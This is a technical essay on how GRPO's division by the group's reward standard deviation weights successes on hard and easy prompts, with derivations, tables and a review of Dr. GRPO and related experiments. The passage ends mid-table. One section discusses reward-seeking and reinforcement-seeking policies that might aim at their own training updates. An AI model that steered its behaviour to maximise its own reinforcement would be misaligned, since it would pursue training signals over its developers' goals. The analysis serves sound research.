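# Standard-deviation scaling in group-relative advantages, and which successes it reinforces most

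## From reward to reinforcement in group-relative training

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is an algorithm for training large language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own output rather than by copying worked examples. Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and it became widely known through *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's account of how it trained a reasoning model. Under GRPO, the model answers the same prompt several times. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

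How much more or less likely each answer becomes depends on how its reward compares with the rest of the group's. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. Subtracting the mean is standard practice, but dividing by the standard deviation is not. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that the division causes a "question-level difficulty bias" and proposed Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division.

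### Training on answers that a program can check

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. In reinforcement learning, the policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here the policy is the model, and training changes it by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities.

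In the older practice that Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the policy generates answers and a reward model, a second neural network, scores them. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced the reward model with a program that checks the answer and returns a fixed reward if it is correct and zero otherwise, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In each round, as *ReSyn* (2026) describes it, the trainer draws a question, the model generates several candidate solutions, the checker marks each one 1 or 0, and the optimizer adjusts the parameters to make solutions marked 1 more likely and those marked 0 less likely. The next round starts from the updated model. DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps to train R1-Zero, the version of its model that learned by reinforcement alone.

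The checker's method depends on the subject. For mathematics, DeepSeek's program compared the model's final answer with a reference answer and assigned 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For competition programming, it ran the model's code against test cases. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data because their correctness is hard to determine automatically. It also added a separate reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. The correctness reward alone is always 1 or 0, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

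A reward of 1 means that the checker accepted the answer, and checkers make mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the checker as a noisy channel that sometimes rejects correct answers and sometimes accepts wrong ones. Even an accurate check of the final answer can reward bad reasoning. According to Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research*, the team behind Kimi k1.5, another reasoning model, removed multiple-choice and true/false questions from its data because a model can guess the right option. DeepSeek, by contrast, trained on 22,000 multiple-choice science questions.

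A *sample* is one complete answer that the model generates during training (many papers use "rollout"). The $G$ samples for one prompt form a *group*, and a sample's *siblings* are the other samples in its group. The *pass rate*, $p$, is the probability that one sample from the current policy succeeds on a given prompt, so hard prompts have a low pass rate and easy prompts a high one. It depends on both the prompt and the policy, so a prompt's pass rate may be 0.1 early in training and rise to 0.9 later. $p$ can't be observed directly, but it can be estimated by sampling. The Kimi team generated ten answers to every prompt and used the share of correct ones as its measure of difficulty.

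### Policy gradient, baseline and advantage

With rewards of 1 and 0, the expected reward on a prompt is the pass rate, and training should move the parameters in the direction that raises it. The checker is an ordinary program whose verdict on a given answer does not depend on the model's parameters, so it provides no gradient to follow. *Policy gradient* methods instead use the gradient of the model's own log-probabilities. For a sample $y$ to a prompt $x$, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters $\theta$ to make that sample more likely. Multiplying this gradient by the sample's reward and averaging over many samples estimates the gradient of the expected reward.

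The formula has room for one more quantity, which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, write as $b$:

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[(R(y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $R(y)$ is the reward and $b$ is the *baseline*, a number subtracted from every reward. Any $b$ that does not depend on the sample $y$ gives the same average. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, so an equal push on every sample averages to zero when each sample is weighted by how often the model produces it.

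The baseline is useful because it usually reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average. Without a baseline, on a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9, each success's update is multiplied by 1 and each failure's by 0, so the trainer has to average many large updates to find the modest difference between them. With a baseline of 0.9, the multipliers are 0.1 for a success and −0.9 for a failure, and the average squared multiplier drops from 0.9 to 0.09. In a large model, this usually makes the estimate far less noisy for the same number of samples.

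The resulting multiplier on a sample's gradient is called the *advantage*. A positive advantage makes the sample more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger magnitude makes the update stronger. The natural baseline is the expected reward on the prompt, which is the pass rate. The pass rate is unknown, so the trainer must estimate it.

### A group in place of a value model

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm from which Shao and colleagues derived GRPO, makes the estimate with a value model, an additional neural network trained alongside the policy to predict the remaining reward from the text written so far. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for dropping the value model. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds substantial memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because it has to make a prediction at every token, while usually only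 the last token of an answer receives a score. *DeepSeek-R1* adds a difficulty specific to long reasoning. A model that checks its own work may retract something it wrote a page earlier, so a partial answer is a weak guide to the final reward.

GRPO estimates the baseline by brute sampling. The model answers the prompt $G$ times, and the average reward of the group stands in for the value model's prediction. This would not have worked with the earlier custom in training on human feedback, which, as Interconnects recounts, was to generate one answer per prompt in each batch. One answer leaves nothing to compare. With rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of sample $i$ is

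$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

When the only reward comes at the end, every token in the sample receives this same advantage, so the update raises the probability of a successful answer as a whole, including any mistaken steps. The full algorithm also restrains the update in two ways that do not affect the calculation of the advantage. It clips the incentive to move a token's probability far in one batch, and it penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

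The group mean includes the reward of the sample being judged, which breaks the rule for baselines, but the effect is trivial. Bay and Yearick show that subtracting the group mean gives exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the result of subtracting the mean of the other samples in the group, which is a legitimate baseline. In a group of eight, the factor is 7/8 for every sample on every prompt, and a slightly larger learning rate makes up for it. The formula therefore adds only the denominator to what policy-gradient methods have long used.

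*DeepSeekMath* gives an argument for using the mean as a baseline, but introduces division by the standard deviation simply as part of normalizing the rewards. Those rewards came from a learned reward model, with 64 samples for each question. A reward model's scores have no natural unit, and their spread can differ between questions, so putting every group on a common scale has an obvious appeal. A checker that returns 1 or 0 already uses a common scale, but DeepSeek kept the formula unchanged when it moved to rule-based rewards for R1-Zero, with 16 samples for each of 32 questions at every step.

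The results made the recipe popular. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. That gain came from the whole recipe, so it isn't evidence that dividing by the standard deviation helps. GRPO also doesn't clearly learn better than PPO, the method it replaced. In DeepSeek's own comparison on MATH, a set of competition problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting but came close to it after careful tuning. In 2025, Interconnects wrote that GRPO "is not a special RL algorithm" and pointed to Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project that got strong results with PPO. The case for GRPO over PPO rests mainly on cost and convenience. Bay and Yearick call GRPO the "workhorse" of current training with verifiable rewards.

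### Equal rewards, unequal reinforcement

The *reward* of a sample is the number the checker assigns to it. *Reinforcement* is how much more or less likely the resulting policy update makes that sample and the patterns of computation that produced it. People often use the two words interchangeably, which does little harm when reinforcement is proportional to reward, but under GRPO the two are not proportional.

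Suppose the model answers a hard prompt eight times and succeeds once. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875}$, or about 0.33, so the success receives an advantage of $0.875 / 0.33$, about 2.65. On an easy prompt, the model succeeds seven times out of eight. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is the same, so each success receives an advantage of $0.125 / 0.33$, about 0.38. Every success earned a reward of 1, but the update multiplies the gradient of the success on the hard prompt by a number seven times as large as the one it uses for each success on the easy prompt.

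The sevenfold gap is already present before the division, when the two advantages are 0.875 and 0.125. Both groups have the same standard deviation, so dividing by it multiplies both advantages by about three and leaves their ratio unchanged. The division does change how these groups compare with one whose results are more evenly mixed. If four of the eight samples succeed, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the division only doubles the advantages. Relative to such a prompt, the division adds weight to both very hard and very easy prompts. The extra weight is largest for the rare success on a hard prompt and the rare failure on an easy one, where the one wrong answer among seven right ones receives −2.65.

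Reward and reinforcement differ most when all eight samples succeed. Each sample earns a reward of 1, which equals the group mean, so the group contributes no gradient. A group in which all eight samples fail also contributes no gradient. A group of either kind is a *silent group*.

How strongly training reinforces a sample depends on its advantage, the learning rate, clipping, and the other prompts in the batch. Two samples with equal advantages can still change in probability by different amounts because their gradients differ. The advantage is the factor that the rewards in the group determine, and it is where equal rewards in different groups are first weighted differently.

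This bears on the AI safety question of what a model trained this way might come to aim at. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes models that aim at high reward from models with similar aims, such as high reinforcement for each individual action. A *reward-seeking* policy chooses actions because it expects them to earn reward on the current episode, which here is a single answer to a single prompt. A *reinforcement-seeking* policy chooses actions because it expects the training update to make them more likely. Neither definition requires feelings or desires. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats such motivations as a way to predict a system's outputs from its inputs, without claiming that anything inside the network resembles a motive.

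Redwood Research observes that basic policy-gradient training reinforces an action in proportion to its return, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. With a single reward at the end of the answer, a policy that pursued return on each action would behave exactly like one that pursued reward on the episode. In GRPO, reinforcement is no longer proportional to return, because the gradient is multiplied by an advantage that depends on the results of the other samples in the group as well as the sample's own. Successes on hard and easy prompts are therefore worth the same to a reward-seeking policy but may be worth very different amounts to a reinforcement-seeking one.

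Dividing by the standard deviation therefore raises two independent questions. The first is whether it is a good training rule, given the weight it adds to very easy and very hard prompts. The second is what a policy that aimed at reinforcement would do under that rule, and on which prompts it would spend its effort.

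## How large the reinforcement of one success is

Suppose that $k$ of the $G$ samples in a group succeed and the other $G-k$ fail. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean reward is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{k}{G}\left(1-\frac{k}{G}\right)} = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

A success lies $1-k/G$ above the mean, and a failure lies $k/G$ below it. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, divide these distances by $\sigma$ and simplify:

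$$A_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

The advantage of each success depends only on the ratio of failures to successes in its group. With three failures for every success, each success receives an advantage of $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73, whether the group has four samples or sixteen. A failure's advantage is the negative reciprocal of a success's advantage, so it is small in magnitude when the success's advantage is large.

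The table applies the formulas to groups of eight. The *mean-only advantage*, which Dr. GRPO uses, is the reward minus the group mean.

| Successes out of 8 | $\sigma$ | Success, mean-only | Failure, mean-only | Success, divided | Failure, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.875 | −0.125 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.125 | −0.875 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

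These are the advantages that samples receive once the group's results are known. The amount a sample gains by succeeding instead of failing is a separate quantity, because its result also changes the group's mean and standard deviation.

### Separating the mean from the division

Dividing by $\sigma$ leaves the sevenfold gap between the first and last rows unchanged because $\sigma$ is the same in both. More generally, if $k$ samples succeed in one group and $G-k$ in another, the two groups have the same $\sigma$, and a success in the first has $(G-k)/k$ times the advantage of a success in the second, with or without the division. The preference for rare successes over common ones therefore comes from subtracting the mean, and switching to Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, does not remove it.

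Dividing by the standard deviation increases the magnitude of advantages in lopsided groups relative to evenly split ones. In a group of eight, a lone success receives 1.75 times the advantage of a success in an even split without the division, and 2.65 times with it. A success in a group with seven successes receives 0.25 times as much as one in an even split without the division, and 0.38 times as much with it. Both ratios rise by a factor of 1.51, which is the standard deviation of an evenly split group divided by that of a group with one or seven successes. The same factor applies to failures, so the advantage of a lone failure on an easy prompt rises from 1.75 to 2.65 times the magnitude of a failure's advantage in an even split.

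Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* that, for a group of eight with rewards of 0 and 1, dividing by the standard deviation stays within a factor of 1.51 of dividing by a constant. The limit rises with group size, because a larger group can have a more uneven split between successes and failures. It is about 2.1 for groups of 16, the size DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, about 4 for groups of 64 and about 8 for groups of 256.

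The difference between the two rules is clearest on very hard prompts. In a large group, the fraction of successes $k/G$ is close to the pass rate $p$, so a success receives about $1-p$ without dividing by the standard deviation. This never exceeds 1, and it rises only from 0.9 at a pass rate of 0.1 to 0.999 at a pass rate of 0.001. With the division, a success receives about $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is close to $1/\sqrt{p}$ for small $p$ and rises from 3 to about 32 over the same range.

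Group size limits this growth. A successful sample belongs to its own group, so $k$ is at least 1 and the advantage is at most $\sqrt{G-1}$. Fatemi and colleagues' values for a lone success are 2.65 in a group of 8, 3.87 in a group of 16, 7.94 in a group of 64 and 15.97 in a group of 256. The advantage depends on the number of successes in the group and not on the pass rate itself, so a lone success gets the same advantage on a hard prompt as on a nearly impossible one. In a group of eight, a success is the only one 93% of the time on a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 and almost always on a prompt with a pass rate of 0.0001, and a lone success on either prompt receives 2.65.

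### From one sample to the whole prompt

So far we have compared single samples. A prompt's update sums the contributions of its whole group, and the ranking by these sums is different.

Write $s_i$ for the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ of sample $i$. Statisticians call this gradient the *score*, which has nothing to do with the reward. Let $\bar{s}_+$ be the mean score of the correct samples and $\bar{s}_-$ the mean score of the incorrect ones. All $k$ correct samples have the same advantage, so together they contribute that advantage times $k\bar{s}_+$. The incorrect samples likewise contribute theirs times $(G-k)\bar{s}_-$. The update for the prompt is then

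$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i s_i = \frac{1}{G}\left(k\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}\;\bar{s}_+ - (G-k)\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}\;\bar{s}_-\right)$$

Both coefficients inside the brackets simplify to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}$. Dividing by $G$ turns this into the standard deviation:

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. The standard deviation $\sigma$, which divides every advantage, ends up multiplying the whole update. Without the division, every advantage would be $\sigma$ times as large, so the multiplier would be $\sigma^2$. The identity is exact for any mixed group and any model if the rewards are 0 or 1 and the update is the first one after sampling, before clipping has any effect. It leaves out the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

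The second table sets the largest single advantage in a group beside two measures of the group as a whole.

| Successes out of 8 | Largest advantage, divided | Average magnitude, divided | Prompt multiplier with division ($\sigma$) | Prompt multiplier without ($\sigma^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 2.65 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

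An evenly split group has the largest multiplier whether or not advantages are divided by the standard deviation. The division lowers the ratio of its multiplier to that of a group with only one success from about 2.3 to about 1.5.

The average magnitude of the advantages in a group rises with the variance of its rewards. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Is Better*, prove that the magnitudes add up to $2G\sigma$. In a group of eight, the total is 5.3 with a lone success and 8 with an even split. Descriptions of GRPO often suggest otherwise. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), for example, states that prompts with high variance contribute smaller advantages than prompts with low variance, which is correct for the largest advantage in each group but not for the average.

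The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so the successes' positive advantages equal the failures' negative advantages in total size. In a group of eight, a lone success has an advantage of 2.65, while four successes have an advantage of 1 each, for a total of 4. A hard prompt with one success therefore produces less total positive reinforcement than an evenly split one, but all of it goes to a single answer.

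An example from *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) shows how misleading the advantage of a single answer can be. In a group of eight correct answers, each answer has an advantage of zero. Adding one made-up failure with a reward of 0 raises each correct answer's advantage to 0.33. With eight such failures it is 0.97, and with 56 it is 2.62, although the model's own answers have not changed. Adding more failures would keep raising the advantage, but the paper warns that a larger advantage does not lead to better performance.

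The identity also explains why Liu and colleagues argued that GRPO gives too much weight to very hard and very easy prompts, while Dai and colleagues argue that it gives too little to hard ones. Liu and colleagues compare GRPO with the mean-only rule, whose multiplier is $\sigma^2$, and Dai and colleagues compare it with a rule under which every mixed group has the same total. GRPO's multiplier, $\sigma$, falls between those of the other two rules, so both descriptions are accurate, and the researchers disagree only about which comparison matters.

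Bay and Yearick describe $\sigma$ as the length of the update. This holds in the one-parameter model they use for much of their analysis, where $\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-$ always equals 1. In a language model, that difference is a vector whose length varies from group to group. If only one sample succeeds, $\bar{s}_+$ is the gradient of that single answer and includes the effects of incidental details in its wording, some of which would average out if four samples succeeded.

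In every mixed group, the squares of GRPO's advantages add up to $G$. If all the samples' gradients were equally long and pointed in unrelated directions, the update would have the same length for every mixed group, however lopsided. Dai and colleagues treat the sum of the advantage magnitudes as a good approximation to the size of the update, but it is actually an upper bound, reached only when the samples' contributions point in the same direction. It is safer to say that $\sigma$ scales the consistent part of the update, which reflects a stable difference between right and wrong answers. A lopsided group may still move the parameters just as far, but with more of the movement being noise.

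### Silent groups

The samples in a group are independent draws, so for a prompt with pass rate $p$ the probability that all of them succeed or all of them fail, which leaves the group silent, is

$$P(\text{silent}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With eight samples, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 produces a silent group less than 1% of the time. The probability is 43% at a pass rate of 0.1 or 0.9, 66% at 0.05 or 0.95, and 92% at 0.01 or 0.99. Doubling the group size to 16 lowers the probability from 43% to 19% at 0.1 or 0.9, but only from 92% to 85% at 0.01 or 0.99. If the pass rate is exactly 0 or 1, every group is silent, regardless of size. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be silent on Big-Math, a large collection of mathematics problems. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards silent groups and samples more prompts to replace them.

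The division has no effect on a silent group, because its samples all have the same reward. This limits the extra weight that very hard and very easy prompts get in practice. Bay and Yearick give an exact formula for the average of $\sigma$ over all the groups a prompt might produce, counting silent groups as zero. With eight samples, the average is about 0.46 at a pass rate of 0.5 and 0.12 at a pass rate of 0.05, a ratio of about 3.9 to 1. In very large groups the ratio would be 2.3 to 1, and without the division it is 5.3 to 1 at any group size. The division therefore reduces the ratio less in groups of eight than in the large-group limit. Bay and Yearick note that in that limit, GRPO in effect maximizes an arcsine transform of the pass rate instead of the pass rate itself.

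Larger groups close this gap, but how large the group must be depends on the pass rate. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 needs 11 samples for its average update to come within 5% of the large-group value, while a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 needs 69.

### Insensitivity to the size of the reward

Multiplying every reward in a group by the same positive number leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, because the distances from the mean and the standard deviation are both multiplied by that number. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the advantages either. They therefore depend only on the relative spacing of the rewards within the group.

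Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences between rewards. This does no harm with rewards of 0 and 1, because every success exceeds every failure by the same amount, but it can matter a great deal with graded rewards. Suppose seven of eight samples receive the same reward and one receives $\delta$ more. That sample's reward is $\tfrac{7}{8}\delta$ above the mean, and the standard deviation is $\tfrac{\sqrt{7}}{8}\delta$. The $\delta$ cancels, so the sample's advantage is $\sqrt{7}$, or 2.65, whether $\delta$ is 0.01 or 1. Without the division, its advantage would be 0.00875 in the first case and 0.875 in the second.

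Groups of two are the extreme case. The better sample's reward is above the mean by half the difference between the two rewards, and the standard deviation is also half that difference. Dividing one by the other leaves only the sign of the difference, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. The better sample receives an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference.

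*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that multiplies the rewards on each prompt by a factor chosen for that prompt. With rewards of 0 and 1, dividing by the standard deviation cancels this factor, while subtracting only the mean preserves it. A trainer who divides by the standard deviation and wants a hard prompt to count double therefore has to apply the factor to the advantages afterwards.

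The larger concern is that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges reward differences too small to mean anything. Li and colleagues ran into this problem while training models to recommend films, books and music from Reddit threads in which several people had answered the same request. One natural reward for a suggested title is the share of those people who named it. Suppose 40 people answered, and only one of the eight sampled lists has a title that any of them named. The reward for that title is 1/40 if one person named it and 1 if all 40 did, but the division gives it the same advantage in both cases.

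With this reward, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model diverged after about 850 steps, and its measured drift from the reference model rose from 0.6 to 47. A 2-billion-parameter Qwen model trained normally once the researchers added a control on answer length, and it did about as well as with a 0/1 reward. Because the runs differed in both the model and the length control, it is unclear which of the two prevented the collapse. Li and colleagues regard the fortyfold amplification as a worst case rather than the typical outcome. They also found that dividing by each group's own standard deviation helped the Qwen model under both kinds of reward.

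Noise is a stronger objection to dividing by the standard deviation when the rewards come from a learned reward model. If eight answers are about equally good, most of the spread in their rewards may be error, and the division scales that error up to the size of a real difference. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of the answers with such a reward model, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the squared error of a prompt's gradient estimate. For a given amount of noise, the bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards. The bound is zero when the noise term is zero, so it gives no reason to avoid the division when the checker is exact.

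Graded rewards can also give a learning signal to a group that would otherwise have none. When training agents on long tasks, developers sometimes add a shaping reward, a small bonus for useful behaviour along the way. Suppose that one of eight attempts fails the task but earns a bonus of 0.01. If another attempt completes the task and earns 1, the standard deviation is about 0.33, and the bonus raises the first attempt's advantage only about 0.03 above those of the other failures. If all eight attempts fail, the bonus is the only source of variation, so the standard deviation falls to 0.0033 and the same bonus raises the attempt's advantage about 3 above the rest. Under the mean-only rule, the gap would be 0.01 in both cases.

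*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies this amplification in agents that rarely succeed. It compares GRPO with the mean-only rule and reports that dividing by the standard deviation was all that separated catastrophic training runs from benign ones. On the hardest tasks, even a tiny second reward can therefore cause groups that would have contributed nothing to produce full-strength updates towards whatever that reward measures.

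### Constants, conventions and the optimizer

Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero when all rewards in a group are equal. Li and colleagues add 0.0001. With rewards of 0 and 1, a mixed group of eight has a standard deviation of at least 0.33, so the constant changes its advantages by at most about 0.03%. The effect is larger when the rewards are nearly equal. If one response's reward is 0.01 above seven equal rewards, its advantage is 2.57 instead of 2.65. If the lead is only 0.0003, the advantage is about half of 2.65.

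Published advantages also vary with the definition of the standard deviation. The population version, used in the tables above, divides the sum of squared deviations by $G$. The sample version divides it by $G-1$, so it is slightly larger and gives smaller advantages. With eight samples, every advantage is about 6% smaller, and a lone success receives 2.47 instead of 2.65. The reduction is the same for all groups of the same size, so it does not change how prompts compare with one another.

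The overall size of the advantages has a limited effect on training. Fatemi and colleagues point out that not dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages in a group of eight nearly three times smaller. That factor applies when the group has one success, and it falls to two when successes and failures are evenly split. Most of the reduction is common to all mixed groups, so a higher learning rate can make up for it. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, does much of this automatically, because it divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of that parameter's recent gradients. If every gradient became half as large and stayed that way, the steps would eventually return to almost their old size.

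However, Adam can't restore the balance between prompts, because it rescales the gradient after the trainer has added the prompts' contributions together. Suppose a batch contains one evenly split group and one group with a single success. The first group's multiplier is about 1.5 times the second's with division by the standard deviation and 2.3 times without it, and in either case Adam rescales both contributions together.

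## The case for removing the division

Liu and colleagues object to this shift in the balance between prompts. They take the goal of training to be maximizing expected reward, which is the checker's score averaged over the training questions and the model's answers to them. With rewards of 0 and 1, that is the average pass rate on the training questions. A trainer who wants to raise it should follow its gradient.

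Liu and colleagues derive the policy gradient, which multiplies each token's log-probability gradient by the reward that follows the token, minus a baseline. They use the group's mean reward as the baseline. The resulting advantage is the reward minus that mean, apart from a constant factor that the learning rate absorbs. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and by the length of the answer. Neither term appears in the derived gradient, so they conclude that neither belongs in the objective.

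Dividing by the standard deviation gives gains on some prompts more weight than gains on others. A rise of one percentage point in the pass rate adds the same amount to the average on any prompt, and the mean-only rule weights all such gains equally. In large groups, the division multiplies each prompt's gradient by about $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the pass rate. This factor is 2 at a pass rate of 0.5, 3.3 at 0.1 or 0.9, and 10 at 0.01 or 0.99, so a point gained on a prompt that the model almost always solves counts five times as much as a point gained on one that it solves half the time. Liu and colleagues call this the question-level difficulty bias. It is much milder in groups of eight, where the ratio is at most 1.51.

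### Why a batch-wide divisor is different

Liu and colleagues do not object to normalizing advantages in general. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that normalization keeps very large advantages from making the update too aggressive and tiny ones from making it vanish. It usually uses the standard deviation of the whole batch, so every prompt has the same divisor.

In a batch of two groups of eight, one with a single success and one with four, the mean-only advantages of a success are 0.875 and 0.5, a ratio of 1.75. Dividing both by the standard deviation of all sixteen advantages, 0.42, gives 2.06 and 1.18 and leaves the ratio unchanged, whereas dividing each group by its own standard deviation gives 2.65 and 1. A batch-wide divisor therefore behaves like a learning rate that varies a little from one batch to the next. A prompt still counts for slightly more if it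 lands in a batch with little spread, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the statistics are noisy when the batch is small.

*REINFORCE++* (2025) is the usual reference for batch-wide normalization in language-model training. In one version, a batch of 1,024 samples contains four answers to each of 256 prompts, and the standard deviation covers all 1,024. In the basic version, the model answers each prompt only once, so the mean has to come from the whole batch too. If the rewards are just 0 and 1, every success then receives the same advantage however hard its prompt was, and rare successes lose the extra credit that subtracting a group mean would give them.

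### What the Dr. GRPO experiment found

Liu and colleagues tested their proposal by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model from Alibaba, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. Both runs used questions from the MATH training set and gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They evaluated both trained models on five mathematics benchmarks: AIME 2024, AMC, MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

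Answers grew longer under both rules as the reward rose, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward began to rise more slowly. On the benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO. Liu and colleagues claim that the model reasons as well as before while using fewer tokens, but they do not claim that the change improves accuracy.

Dr. GRPO's results are weak evidence about dividing by the standard deviation, because Dr. GRPO also removes another part of GRPO, the division of each answer's loss by its number of tokens. With that length term, a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens gets half the penalty per token of a wrong answer of 1,000, so training does less to discourage long wrong answers. Removing the term should make wrong answers shorter, and they did get shorter. Liu and colleagues also attribute the excess length to this term. The difficulty bias has no obvious implication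 for length. We would look for its effect in accuracy, which hardly changed.

The paper's other results also don't isolate the effect of removing the division. In a second comparison, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining, GRPO again produced longer answers than Dr. GRPO, but the two methods again differed in both the length and standard-deviation terms. The paper's best-known result is a score of 43.3% on AIME 2024, or 13 of 30 problems, for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO. The table compares that model with models from other projects, not with one trained by the same recipe using GRPO.

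*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) repeated the comparison with a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. After 80 training steps, Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 with two random seeds, while a single run of standard GRPO reached 0.526. The gap between the two Dr. GRPO runs is about as large as the gap between the better one and GRPO. The paper concludes that normalization hardly matters at this scale, but notes that every variant was still changing when the runs stopped.

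### Experiments that change only the divisor

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran a far larger comparison that did not include the length term. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Polaris-53K, a collection of mathematics problems, with 48 prompts per step and 16 samples per prompt. One run divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, one divided them by the batch's, and one did not divide them. The runs in this stage of the study used 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours each, and all three options performed similarly. They adopted the batch-wide divisor because they considered it theoretically sound and found it marginally better.

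Khatri and colleagues tested normalization again with their full recipe, replacing its batch-wide divisor with GRPO's per-group one in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. They fitted a curve to each run's pass rate on 1,000 held-out prompts to estimate the ceiling it was approaching. The recipe's ceiling was 0.61, and the swap changed it by at most 0.02, the margin of error they had estimated from three identical runs. By comparison, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision had raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in their earlier tests. They list normalization among the choices that mainly affect how quickly a run approaches its ceiling.

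This result is hard to reconcile with the difficulty-bias argument, because the held-out pass rate is nearly the quantity that Liu and colleagues want training to follow. If the division did real harm by pulling training away from that quantity, the harm should show up here. Still, an average can hide a gain on hard prompts that cancels a loss on middling ones. The longer runs also permanently dropped any prompt whose pass rate had reached 0.9. That removed most of the easy prompts, to which the division adds weight, although the shorter runs had no such filter.

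In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) got a more favourable result for removal. They trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on separate sets of 5,000 easy and 5,000 hard problems, with eight samples per prompt. Removing the standard deviation made training more stable and more effective on the easy set, but made little difference on the hard set. Their explanation is that the model soon gets nearly all the easy problems right, so the standard deviation becomes tiny and dividing by it makes the gradients very large.

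That explanation doesn't fit GRPO's own divisor. In a group of eight samples that includes rewards of both 0 and 1, the standard deviation can't fall below 0.33. Across a whole batch, it can fall much lower. If 99% of the batch's answers are correct, the standard deviation is about 0.1 and each failure receives an advantage of almost −10. The plot compares batch-wide normalization with and without division by the standard deviation. The instability on easy data is therefore evidence against dividing by the batch's standard deviation when nearly every answer is correct, but it is little evidence about how GRPO weights one prompt against another.

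A second, more relevant experiment in *Tricks or Traps?* subtracted the group mean in every run and compared dividing by the group's standard deviation with dividing by the batch's. Dividing by the batch's did clearly better for both model sizes, but the results are shown as smoothed accuracy curves, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. The paper attributes the improvement to the smaller gradients that this divisor produces. If so, the benefit came from smaller steps, and a lower learning rate might have achieved the same with GRPO's division left in place.

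### Agents, mazes and several rewards

Results outside mathematics are less favorable to simply deleting the divisor. *SeeUPO* (2026) trained agents with its own group-relative method and evaluated them on AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks by operating simulated apps, and on BFCL v4, a test of calling software functions. The table gives the average success rate over four attempts, in percent.

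| Divisor | AppWorld | BFCL v4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.91 | 54.25 | 47.08 |
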